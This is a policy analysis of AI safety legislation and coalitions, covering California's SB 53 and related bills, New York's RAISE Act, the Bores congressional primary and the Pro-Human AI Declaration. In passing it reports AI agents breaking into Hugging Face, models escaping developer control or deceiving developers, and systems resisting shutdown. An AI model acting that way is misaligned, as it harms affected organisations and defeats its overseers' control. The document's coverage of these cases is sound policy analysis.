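Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's second attempt at a law on catastrophic AI risk, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Much of the coalition behind SB 1047 supported the new bill, and more unions and children's groups joined. But SB 53 was also far milder, and the big AI companies, which had fought SB 1047, did not fight it. Two weeks later Newsom vetoed a bill on automated management and another on children's chatbots. Comparing these bills gives some idea of how much a broad coalition helps, and whether safety groups help their partners in return.

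### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

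SB 53 sets no standard for how good a developer's framework has to be, so a company can comply by promising little and keeping its promise. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 has no liability like that in SB 1047, under which a developer that spent $200 million on computing for a model that then did harm could have faced a first penalty of up to $20 million.

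Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53's whistleblower protections serve the safety camp but not the ethics camp, even though whistleblower protection had looked like the easiest provision for the two to share. The law protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's disclosure rules. An engineer who found that her company had concealed racial bias in a tenant-screening product would have to rely on California's older protections, which cover reports of illegal conduct.

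Another part of the law revives CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047, and gives labour and public-interest groups a role in planning it. Three of the 14 planners must represent labour organisations, and three more must come from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The planning depends on funding from the legislature.

### What the bill lost on the way

An earlier version of SB 53 had passed the Senate 37–0 and the Assembly's privacy committee 10–0. In early September its author, Scott Wiener, amended it to answer opponents' concerns. Among other changes, he:

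- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protection
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm
- let companies send summaries of the risks of their internal models to the state in confidence instead of publishing them
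- replaced the attorney general's power to update the law's scope with yearly advice to the legislature from the Department of Technology
- barred local governments from regulating frontier models themselves

Some of these changes were major losses for safety advocates. The whistleblower clause no longer covers outside testers who discover a dangerous ability, because they aren't employees. Developers must report a model's escape from their control only if the escape kills or injures someone, or if the model also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in 2026, which injured nobody, might therefore go unreported under this law.

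The unanimous Senate vote suggests that Wiener didn't need the amendments to pass the bill. He probably made them for the governor or the companies. In KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, Wiener thanks Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation".

The final bill kept CalCompute, a computing cluster for universities, but dropped the audits, a central demand of the safety camp. Nothing suggests that Wiener traded the audits for CalCompute, although the outcome resembles the dilution that safety advocates fear from coalitions. Trade associations attacked the bill's penalties and reporting rules but had little to object to in CalCompute.

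### Why this bill succeeded

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor, and the Fund isn't among the 2025 supporters. The committee's list of supporters has 56 entries, but three are for Encode under different names. The Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, the Iron Workers and SEIU California supported both bills. Oakland Privacy, which had asked for amendments to SB 1047 in 2024, fully supported SB 53.

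The new supporters made the coalition more varied. They included the California Federation of Labor Unions, TechEquity Action, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the children's group Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. TechEquity and the Center both work on issues close to the ethics camp's. But the AI Now Institute, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data & Society were again not among the supporters. The committee warned in its analysis that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions, because the amendments had been printed only days earlier. So the list may partly reflect support for the stronger bill that existed before the amendments.

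Opposition shrank more clearly. The same committee had listed 21 opponents of SB 1047 in June 2024, including those who would have accepted an amended bill, but listed only nine for SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations now complained that the bill focused on large developers and overlooked small ones with dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Yet one of the changes meant to satisfy opponents had raised the revenue threshold, which exempted still more developers from the main duties.

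Anthropic supported SB 53. In its letter to the committee, it favored disclosure requirements over the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The company said that it and many of its competitors already did most of what the bill required, but that without a law, competition could tempt them to cut back. OpenAI and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, did not publicly oppose SB 53, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it "a positive step".

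Newsom also had a report from the experts he convened after the 2024 veto. They recommended transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so he could present SB 53 as the result of his own process. But the report doesn't explain the whole bill. Wiener dropped the audits even though the experts had stressed independent evaluation, and the bill includes a threshold based on company size, which they had warned against.

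Between 2024 and 2025, the bill became weaker, its coalition grew broader, companies became friendlier to it, and the governor was better prepared. These changes also affected one another. Anthropic, for example, liked the bill because it was milder. Comparing just two bills can't separate the effects of these changes. Other AI bills from the same session help because they reached the same governor in the same political climate.

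### Bills on workers, automated decisions and children

| Bill | Main requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Signed, September 2025 |
| SB 243 | Tell users when a chatbot might pass for a person; have a procedure for suicidal users | Signed, October 2025 |
| SB 7 | Have a person review automated decisions to discipline or fire workers | Vetoed, October 2025 |
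| AB 1064 | Keep companion chatbots from children if they could foreseeably do certain kinds of harm | Vetoed, October 2025 |
| AB 1018 | Test decision-making software and inform the people it affects | Paused in 2025, died in 2026 |

The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters sponsored SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7*. The bill would have required a human reviewer to have other evidence before confirming a machine's decision to fire someone, and would have let workers see the past year's data about themselves. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, told Newsom that the bill would limit the use of such software without banning it (Gonzalez (2025)). The Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that it treated independent contractors like employees, as Law360 reported. The bill passed the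 Assembly 45–17 and the Senate 28–9, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the Democrat who wrote it, but Newsom vetoed it. The idea returned in 2026 as a ban on firing workers by AI alone.

AB 1018 came closest to the ethics camp's usual demands. It would have required companies to test software that helped decide who got a job, a home or medical care, tell people when it had influenced a decision about them, and let them appeal. Its sponsors were TechEquity Action and SEIU California, and its supporters included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018*. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, was one of 48 groups that signed a letter supporting it. CalChamber (2025) argued that the bill would burden businesses of every size and in every industry, even when their software was low-risk.

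Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan paused her bill, AB 1018, in September 2025. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), TechEquity's Samantha Gordon blamed "massive industry opposition". Bauer-Kahan revived the bill in a much narrower form in August 2026, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). Another amendment on 21 August dealt with organisations covered by federal health privacy law, apparently to exempt them. The bill still failed to pass the Senate before the session ended, according to the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which had opposed it.

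Bauer-Kahan also wrote AB 1064, the stricter of the two chatbot bills. Her original version included independent audits, incident reports and "nutrition labels" for AI products that children use. By September 2025 she had removed these and limited the bill to companion chatbots capable of the worst harm, such as encouraging suicide. The industry group CCIA (2025) and its allies welcomed earlier changes but still opposed the bill. Nearly 70 organisations asked Newsom to sign it, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support*. He vetoed it and signed the milder SB 243, which had also lost its audits.

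Broad support wasn't enough to get a bill signed. AB 1064 failed even though it had at least as many organisations behind it as SB 53, along with grieving parents and the state's paediatricians. Narrowing a bill wasn't enough either, since Bauer-Kahan had cut AB 1064 down drastically. The two bills Newsom signed mostly made companies disclose information and follow procedures they could largely write themselves. The two he vetoed would have stopped a company from offering a product to some customers or firing a worker without a human decision. This pattern supports the view that a bill's content mattered more than the breadth of its support, though it rests on four decisions by one governor.

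The number of businesses affected may matter as much. SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of companies, at least one of which wanted the law. SB 7 and AB 1018 would have affected employers, hospitals and staffing agencies throughout the state, and local governments opposed SB 7 too. Combining the two camps' demands in one bill could therefore add more opponents than supporters. If Wiener had added hiring audits to SB 53, he would have gained little from TechEquity and the unions, who already supported the bill, and he might have drawn opposition from large employers across California.

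### Whether safety groups returned the support

Nearly all the sponsors of the other bills supported SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk that did very little for workers fired by software or teenagers attached to chatbots. The Federation of Labor Unions, TechEquity Action, SEIU California and Common Sense Media are on its list of supporters, and only the Teamsters are missing.

Safety groups returned the support most visibly on AB 1064. Encode supported the bill, and its policy chief, Adam Billen, said in Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025) that children's safety was "not negotiable". His statement appeared on 8 September, while Encode's own bill was still before the legislature, so Encode was willing to campaign for both at once. But Encode had long worked on present harms too, so its support is weak evidence of what Redwood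 Research or the Future of Life Institute would do for a partner.

There is less evidence that AI safety groups supported SB 7 and AB 1018 in return. The legislature's committees described the bills' supporters as labour, consumer, privacy and other advocacy groups, and none of the examples they gave was an AI safety organisation. The committees named only a few supporters of each bill, so some safety groups may have signed letters, but none was a sponsor. A union leader who supported SB 53 in September and saw SB 7 vetoed in October would have good reason to ask safety groups for more support next time.

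Safety groups have a defence for not writing in support of SB 7. Many are small research organisations without lobbyists in Sacramento, and some are charities with limited freedom to lobby. A letter from people who study deceptive AI also might not have impressed a governor worried about costs to employers. But writing one would have taken almost no effort, and it would have shown the unions that safety groups would support them in return.

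### An alliance that OpenAI financed

After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, filed a ballot initiative in November 2025 to revive the protections the veto had blocked. OpenAI responded with a competing initiative. In January 2026 the two sides announced a compromise, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

Other child-safety groups were suspicious. The first emails inviting them to join reportedly did not mention OpenAI. Several signed an open letter claiming that the initiative would shield AI companies from liability and weaken age checks. After meeting its critics in February, Common Sense Media agreed to pause the initiative, and the partners turned to the legislature. To support that effort, they formed the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, a political committee to which OpenAI pledged $10 million. As of April 2026, OpenAI was its only funder.

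In March the coalition asked some of the same groups to endorse its priorities, which were vague and fairly uncontroversial. Some again said they hadn't known how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew when they found out. Nobody has shown that OpenAI dictated those priorities. But OpenAI makes chatbots and was paying for the campaign on how to regulate them, so parents' groups had reason to wonder whether the coalition would ever demand something OpenAI couldn't accept.

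Steyer could reply that the alternative was an expensive contest between two initiatives, with OpenAI free to spend heavily on its own. Child-safety advocates did make progress on 10 September 2026, when Newsom signed laws that require companies to assess risks before they launch a chatbot, with penalties of up to $1 million per child harmed. The coalition may have helped the laws pass by softening OpenAI's opposition, but critics of the initiative can also claim some credit, because they stopped a compromise they considered too weak.

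The way partners learned that OpenAI was funding the coalition did as much damage as the funding itself. If the coalition had named its funders in its first email, it would still have lost those partners, but before it had used their names.

### Auditors without mandatory audits

Audits are the demand that ethics, safety and children's groups most obviously share, but in California they repeatedly failed to get audit requirements into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes how bill authors removed these requirements from SB 53, SB 243, AB 1064 and SB 503, a bill on biased AI in health care. AB 1018 still required audits in July 2026, shortly before it was narrowed and then failed. By then, California had not enacted any law requiring an audit of an AI system.

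Joint lobbying might have saved one of these clauses, but each had its own opponents. Business groups also argued that AI audits had no agreed standards and that nobody could discipline a bad auditor, an objection that applied to every clause. Two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 are meant to fix this. SB 813, by McNerney, sets up a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI systems. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of auditors, with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

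Fathom sponsored SB 813, which drew support from across several of the usual divides. Its supporters included Omidyar Network, one of the foundations behind Humanity AI; the Alliance for Secure AI, led by a Tea Party veteran; Oakland Privacy; and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Encode and Secure AI Project did not support the bill at first. Under the proposal at the time, a commission would write the standards, and Encode objected that the governor would appoint most of its members. Encode asked that the legislature appoint some of them, and McNerney agreed to let it fill two seats, the ones for civil society and workers.

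The version Newsom signed puts the Government Operations Agency in charge and requires working groups to hear from outsiders, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. How much influence ethics groups and unions have will depend on whom the agency invites. The framework is also voluntary, so a company that doesn't want to know whether its hiring software discriminates, or whether its model can deceive its testers, doesn't have to hire an auditor.

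OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two laws, and Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* treated their approval as grounds for suspicion. But the industry wasn't united. TechNet, a trade association, opposed SB 813, and the Chamber of Commerce wanted changes. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported a bill that the Illinois legislature passed in May 2026, which was much like SB 53 but required yearly audits. SB 53 therefore didn't stop another state from adding the requirement that California had given up.

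California must approve its first criteria for these organisations by January 2028. The hardest part may be keeping auditors independent of the companies they inspect. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reproduced by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI provided that access free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

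## What did New York's RAISE Act show?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill had stronger duties than California's SB 53 and penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. Parents, a union leader, an arts group and critics of the technology companies had all urged her to sign, and some of them expected protections that the bill didn't contain. Six months later Alex Bores, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, lost a primary for Congress in which AI money paid for campaigns on both sides.

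### From the June bill to the signed law

Bores introduced the bill on 5 March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes introduced it in the Senate three weeks later. Its Senate sponsors ranged from the democratic socialists Jabari Brisport and Julia Salazar to the Republicans George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. The Senate passed it on 12 June by a near-unanimous vote, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

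As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required the largest developers to write and publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

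New York's legislature traditionally waits for the governor to ask for a bill before sending it, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains. In 2023 Governor Hochul waited until 22 December to request a non-compete ban that had passed in June, then vetoed it. The delay gives a governor time to bargain. She can offer to sign a bill if legislators promise to pass changes, called chapter amendments, in the new year. Hochul spent the last weeks of 2025 negotiating such deals on a backlog of more than 100 bills, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025).

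Governor Hochul's first offer on the RAISE Act copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes a source who saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto". The largest developers already had to obey the same rules in California, so the offer would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish them too. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the approval message in which Hochul defended her changes, objecting that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

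Legislators then won back a few provisions. Hochul signed their rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the June bill with that rewrite, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | In force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
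| Developers with full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Main duty | Publish a safety protocol and adopt appropriate safeguards | Publish and follow a safety framework |
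| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The revenue threshold leaves out well-funded developers with little revenue. The June bill would have imposed full duties on a start-up that spent $150 million on training and earned $50 million a year. Under the final law, that start-up must still publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but the attorney general can seek the penalties in the table only from developers above the threshold.

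Some of the changes strengthened the bill. The final law also covers somewhat smaller disasters and cases where a model evades its developer's control. It creates a developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. City & State quotes Gounardes calling the result "the strongest law in the country".

The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. But this is a smaller victory than it looks, because the deadline now covers a much shorter list of incidents. The June bill counted the theft of a model or a failure of its controls if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The final law uses the narrower list from California's SB 53, which leaves out most thefts and escapes that injure nobody.

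Ethics advocates who want a public record of people harmed by AI will gain little from the RAISE Act's incident reports. Anyone may report an incident to the new office, but the reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law. From 2028, the office will publish information about them once a year, but only in anonymised, combined form.

### What supporters expected from the bill

New York's committees don't publish lists of a bill's supporters and opponents as California's do, so letters and public statements are the best guide to the campaign. In a LessWrong post, *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, one safety advocate urged New Yorkers to ask Hochul not to cut the bill down to match California's SB 53, although the advocate considered even the original "excessively basic".

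Other supporters had broader concerns. Accountable Tech (2025), which campaigns against the power of technology companies, backed the bill with youth activists. In a November newspaper article, *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025), Bores and Wayne Spence, president of a union of state employees, argued that the state should make sure AI serves the public good. The state labour federation, the AFL-CIO, posted the article on its website.

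On 12 December more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children to harm from chatbots or social media, asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), another critic of the large technology companies, organised their letter with ParentsTogether. The parents wrote that the bill would hold back a model that "encourages self-harm in minors". The bill could have done so only if the chatbot contributed to a hundred deaths or serious injuries and its messages to the children amounted to a crime.

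The arts organisation Dance/NYC made a similar mistake in *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025). It presented the bill as a step towards protecting cultural workers and said the bill included outside audits and whistleblower protection. The bill that the legislature passed contained neither. Dance/NYC may have been working from an earlier draft.

In the agreements Sunstein describes, people support the same rule without agreeing on the reasons for it, but some coalition partners misunderstood what the RAISE Act would do. The misunderstanding made the bill more attractive to parents and artists, but it could hurt safety advocates later. A parent who thinks the act protects her son from a companion chatbot may see less need for a law that would, and she may feel deceived when she learns what the act covers.

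### Who opposed it

Technology trade associations began campaigning before the legislature voted. In May 2025 eight organisations, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, and the free-market groups R Street and TechFreedom, signed a joint letter, reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The signatories preferred voluntary good practice, safety research and the enforcement of existing laws. NetChoice later asked for a veto, arguing that the bill punished developers for what criminals did with their products and violated free speech by forcing companies to publish documents.

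The AI Alliance (2025), which represents developers of open models, warned that frontier companies would have to limit access to their work. Field (2025) reports in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the Alliance, whose members include universities, spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements that may have reached more than two million people. Hochul made a small concession to developers of open models in her approval memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If someone else has modified a model, its original developer may explain in an incident report what it doesn't know.

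The bill's sponsors claimed in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that opponents had spent millions. Journalists traced smaller sums. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry group had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state that year.

Lobbying alone doesn't explain how far Hochul went to match the RAISE Act to California's SB 53. Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, according to Transformer's sources, but Hochul ignored those preferences in her first offer. After she signed, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the closer match with California's law because it made companies' obligations more predictable. OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support.

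### Where the ethics camp put its effort

Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or deception, while the RAISE Act deals with catastrophe. The Act therefore gave ethics groups little reason to join the campaign for it. Neither the AI Now Institute nor Data & Society became a public face of the campaign, and distance can't explain this, as it might have in California, because both work from New York. Either could have supported it more quietly, for example by signing a coalition letter that The Tech Oversight Project and others sent on 17 November. The most visible groups either fight the technology companies' power in general or speak for parents, young people and workers.

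Legislators dealt with the ethics camp's concerns in separate bills, with mixed results. In December 2025 Hochul signed one that requires public bodies, from police forces to school districts, to disclose how they use AI. She rejected a health data privacy bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025). The New York AI Act on discriminatory decision software and the BOSS Act on workplace surveillance were more ambitious, and neither became law that year. The legislature also passed a bill to protect children from chatbots that encourage suicide or sexual relationships, and Common Sense Media urged Hochul to sign it.

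Governor Hochul vetoed the health-data bill and weakened the RAISE Act in the same month, so each camp lost something it wanted. But no evidence has emerged that the two camps bargained together or agreed not to interfere with each other. Bloomberg Government describes Hochul as trying to balance bills backed by labour unions against the wishes of industry. With such a governor, two separate campaigns may each win a partial victory, while a joint campaign might have won one partial victory for both.

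### The money in the Bores primary

In November 2025 the industry super PAC Leading the Future made Bores its first target. He was far from the lead in a Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan. The group's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told Weigel that Bores was a tool of the effective altruists. Bores answered that his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman".

Alex Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, by 39% to 35% with most votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Published spending figures are inconsistent. The earliest in the table comes from *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

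| Source | Date | Leading the Future, against Bores | Public First, for Bores | Others for Bores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 17 June | $7.6 million | Over $10 million | $3.5 million pledged |
| Transformer | 24 June | Over $8 million | Over $13 million | $5.8 million |
| NDTV Profit | November | $8 million | $15 million | Not given |

The totals differ mostly because they were taken on different dates. Super PACs must report late spending to the Federal Election Commission within 24 hours, so the totals kept rising until the vote. The $13 million also covers only Jobs and Democracy, one committee in the Public First network, while the $15 million covers the whole network and may include later reports. The other money on the safety side came from You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen ($3.3 million), and DREAM NYC, whose backers include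 AI workers and people with links to effective altruism ($2.5 million). The safety side therefore spent roughly $19 million to $21 million, more than twice what Leading the Future spent.

Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave at least $10 million to support Lasher, bringing outside money on Lasher's side to about $18 million. Lasher also had endorsements from Hochul, his former employer, and Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman. The spending therefore doesn't show that Bores was the favourite and wasted an advantage.

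The attack may even have helped Bores by making him famous. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi put his chance of winning at 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and at 31% the day before the vote. He also trailed by nine points in an April poll but by four or less in May. But safety groups were spending heavily in those months too, so the gains could have come from their advertisements, press coverage of the attack or his own campaign.

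### What voters heard

The contest was mainly about subjects other than catastrophic risk. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company, for taking donations from its employees, and for his support from rival super PACs. Brown and colleagues report that he had left Palantir over its work on immigration enforcement. An industry group thus used two of the ethics camp's favourite subjects, surveillance and corporate money, against the author of a safety law.

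Bores did campaign on frontier AI. He proposed independent safety tests, mandatory reporting and a possible "kill switch" if development became catastrophic. In April he added a tax on AI use and on shares in frontier companies, to pay people whose work AI replaces. But when he explained to Weigel why the industry feared him, he spoke of its control over workers, children and the environment. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center of the AI Storm* (Nichols, 2026) described the race as a battle over how technology would change work, life and society.

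Lasher used almost the same list. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take their advice on children, jobs or the environment. He had promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres and insurance for lost wages, and to resist government use of AI for mass surveillance and civil rights abuses. His promises on surveillance and civil rights matched the ethics camp's priorities. A voter who wanted strict rules for AI could therefore reasonably have chosen either man, so Lasher's victory doesn't show that voters rejected regulation.

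Anthropic's money gave voters another reason to doubt Bores. One reader commented on Transformer's article that he would have more credibility if he weren't "taking millions from Anthropic". One comment doesn't show how many voters agreed, but a safety candidate who campaigns against a few AI giants will find that message harder to defend when another AI company is helping to fund it.

The defeat also hurt the winning side. NDTV Profit reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, abandoned a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after employees objected. In November Public First, a network from the safety camp, helped elect Manny Rutinel to Congress. Rutinel's best-known AI law, which he co-wrote, is Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, the ethics camp's central concern.

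### How much did the breadth of support matter?

Unions, parents and artists can't take much credit for the legislature's vote, because the appeals from Spence, Dance/NYC and the parents came at least five months after it. Those appeals could have influenced the bargaining with Hochul, in which the sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline and gained the new office. She had just received a letter from bereaved parents and might have found it awkward to concede nothing. But legislative leaders had their own reason to resist, since both houses had passed the stronger bill by large majorities. Only someone who took part in the negotiations could say which pressure moved her.

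The record fits the prediction that broad support does more to get a bill considered than to keep it strong. It's a weak test, though, because the broad coalition backed a narrow bill, with nothing on hiring, housing or surveillance. Nobody in New York tested a single coalition, which would have required a bill with demands from both camps and partners who refused to give up either set.

SB 53 probably affected the outcome more than any supporter did. By December Hochul could offer its text as a finished alternative to a tougher bill, so her opening offer already included the concessions Scott Wiener had made in California. Bores was more hopeful, telling City & State that New York had shown SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". New York did go further than California, but only after its legislators had given up the ban on releasing dangerous models.

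## Can left, right, labour and faith groups hold together on AI?

In California and New York, the partners only had to agree on one bill at a time. The Future of Life Institute, the safety organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, began a broader attempt in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026, bringing together about 90 people from unions, churches, parents' groups, progressive campaigns and the pro-Trump right. In March it published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Some signatories have since lobbied Congress together, but they don't seem to have agreed on a bill of their own.

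### How they wrote the declaration

*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a meeting where church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives. Progressives who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president were in the same room as MAGA commentators. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had invited the guests, who didn't know who else was coming until they walked in.

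The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar had produced 23 principles for AI research, endorsed by Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who all now run AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to take over such meetings because of their size and money. Excluding them spared the group the kind of suspicion that the child-safety coalition in California faced over its OpenAI funding. But it also meant that the companies that would have to follow the group's principles had no part in writing them.

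According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), drafting began in a series of earlier workshops, and the guests in New Orleans met to ratify the text. Every position in it won the approval of at least 94% of those present, so at most five of the 90 people in the room objected to any one position. But the figure covers only the positions that stayed in the text. If the organisers dropped the most divisive ones, near-unanimity on the rest is less surprising.

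The signatories include Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Meredith Whittaker of Signal. The organisations that signed include the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. The organising institute at first also claimed the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, but only the federation's Tech Institute had signed. The signatories endorsed only "the spirit" of the principles.

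Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, helped with the drafting but couldn't attend. She told Nguyen that her union alone could put only so much pressure on lawmakers, and that lawmakers would get nervous if other unions, religious groups and allies across the aisle joined in. Her view matches Lorenz's finding that committees respond to varied support, although he studied support for particular bills.

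### Whose principles they are

The declaration has 33 principles under five themes: human control, concentrated power, the "human experience", liberty, and the accountability of companies. AFP's report in Dawn gives the number as 34, probably because the institute's page for the meeting lists one principle twice. The table sorts the principles by the camp that had mainly argued for each one before.

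| Origin | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly AI safety | 6 | No superintelligence without broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support; off-switches; no systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown |
| Mainly AI ethics | 10 | No monopolies; no bailouts; rights over personal data; no undue company influence over regulation |
| Both | 8 | Liability for developers; independent safety standards; labels on AI-generated content |
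| Neither | 9 | Protection of family and faith communities; no legal personhood for AI; no chatbots that cause addiction |

Some principles could go in another row. For example, safety advocates also worry about concentrated power. Harm to children is a present harm, but it's under "neither" because parents' and child-safety groups have led the campaigns against it.

The ethics camp has more principles on the list, but the safety camp's are more demanding. The clause on superintelligence would stop the leading companies from pursuing their declared goal. Under the clause on prosperity, AI's benefits need only "be shared broadly", which any of those companies could endorse. The ethics camp's strongest demand is that people should be able to delete their data, even from AI training sets. Parents also got a specific requirement, that chatbots be tested before release for whether they increase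 suicidal thoughts.

In the preamble, which it wrote itself, the institute condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies similarly accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant people and their families. Transhumanism is also the first item in Gebru and Torres's acronym TESCREAL. A conservative family-policy group and two of the safety movement's harshest critics therefore object to the same set of ideas. The institute also objects to them in the preamble, although DAIR had linked it to those ideas.

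### Discrimination, policing and surveillance

None of these three words appears in the declaration. It might still help a tenant wrongly rejected by a landlord's software, because one principle would keep the landlord legally responsible and another would let the tenant correct the data. But the principle on liberty covers speech, religion and association, and leaves out equal treatment. The declaration also sets no limits on face recognition by the police or on employers who monitor their staff.

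It isn't clear why the drafters left these subjects out. They may have wanted to keep the support of conservatives, who associate biased AI with the quarrel over "woke" chatbots. Conservatives needn't have threatened to walk out, because if a principle needed 94% support, six objectors out of 90 could have blocked it. This explanation works less well for surveillance, which some Republicans also want to restrict. The drafters may instead have been thinking about the companies that build AI rather than the police forces, landlords and employers that use it.

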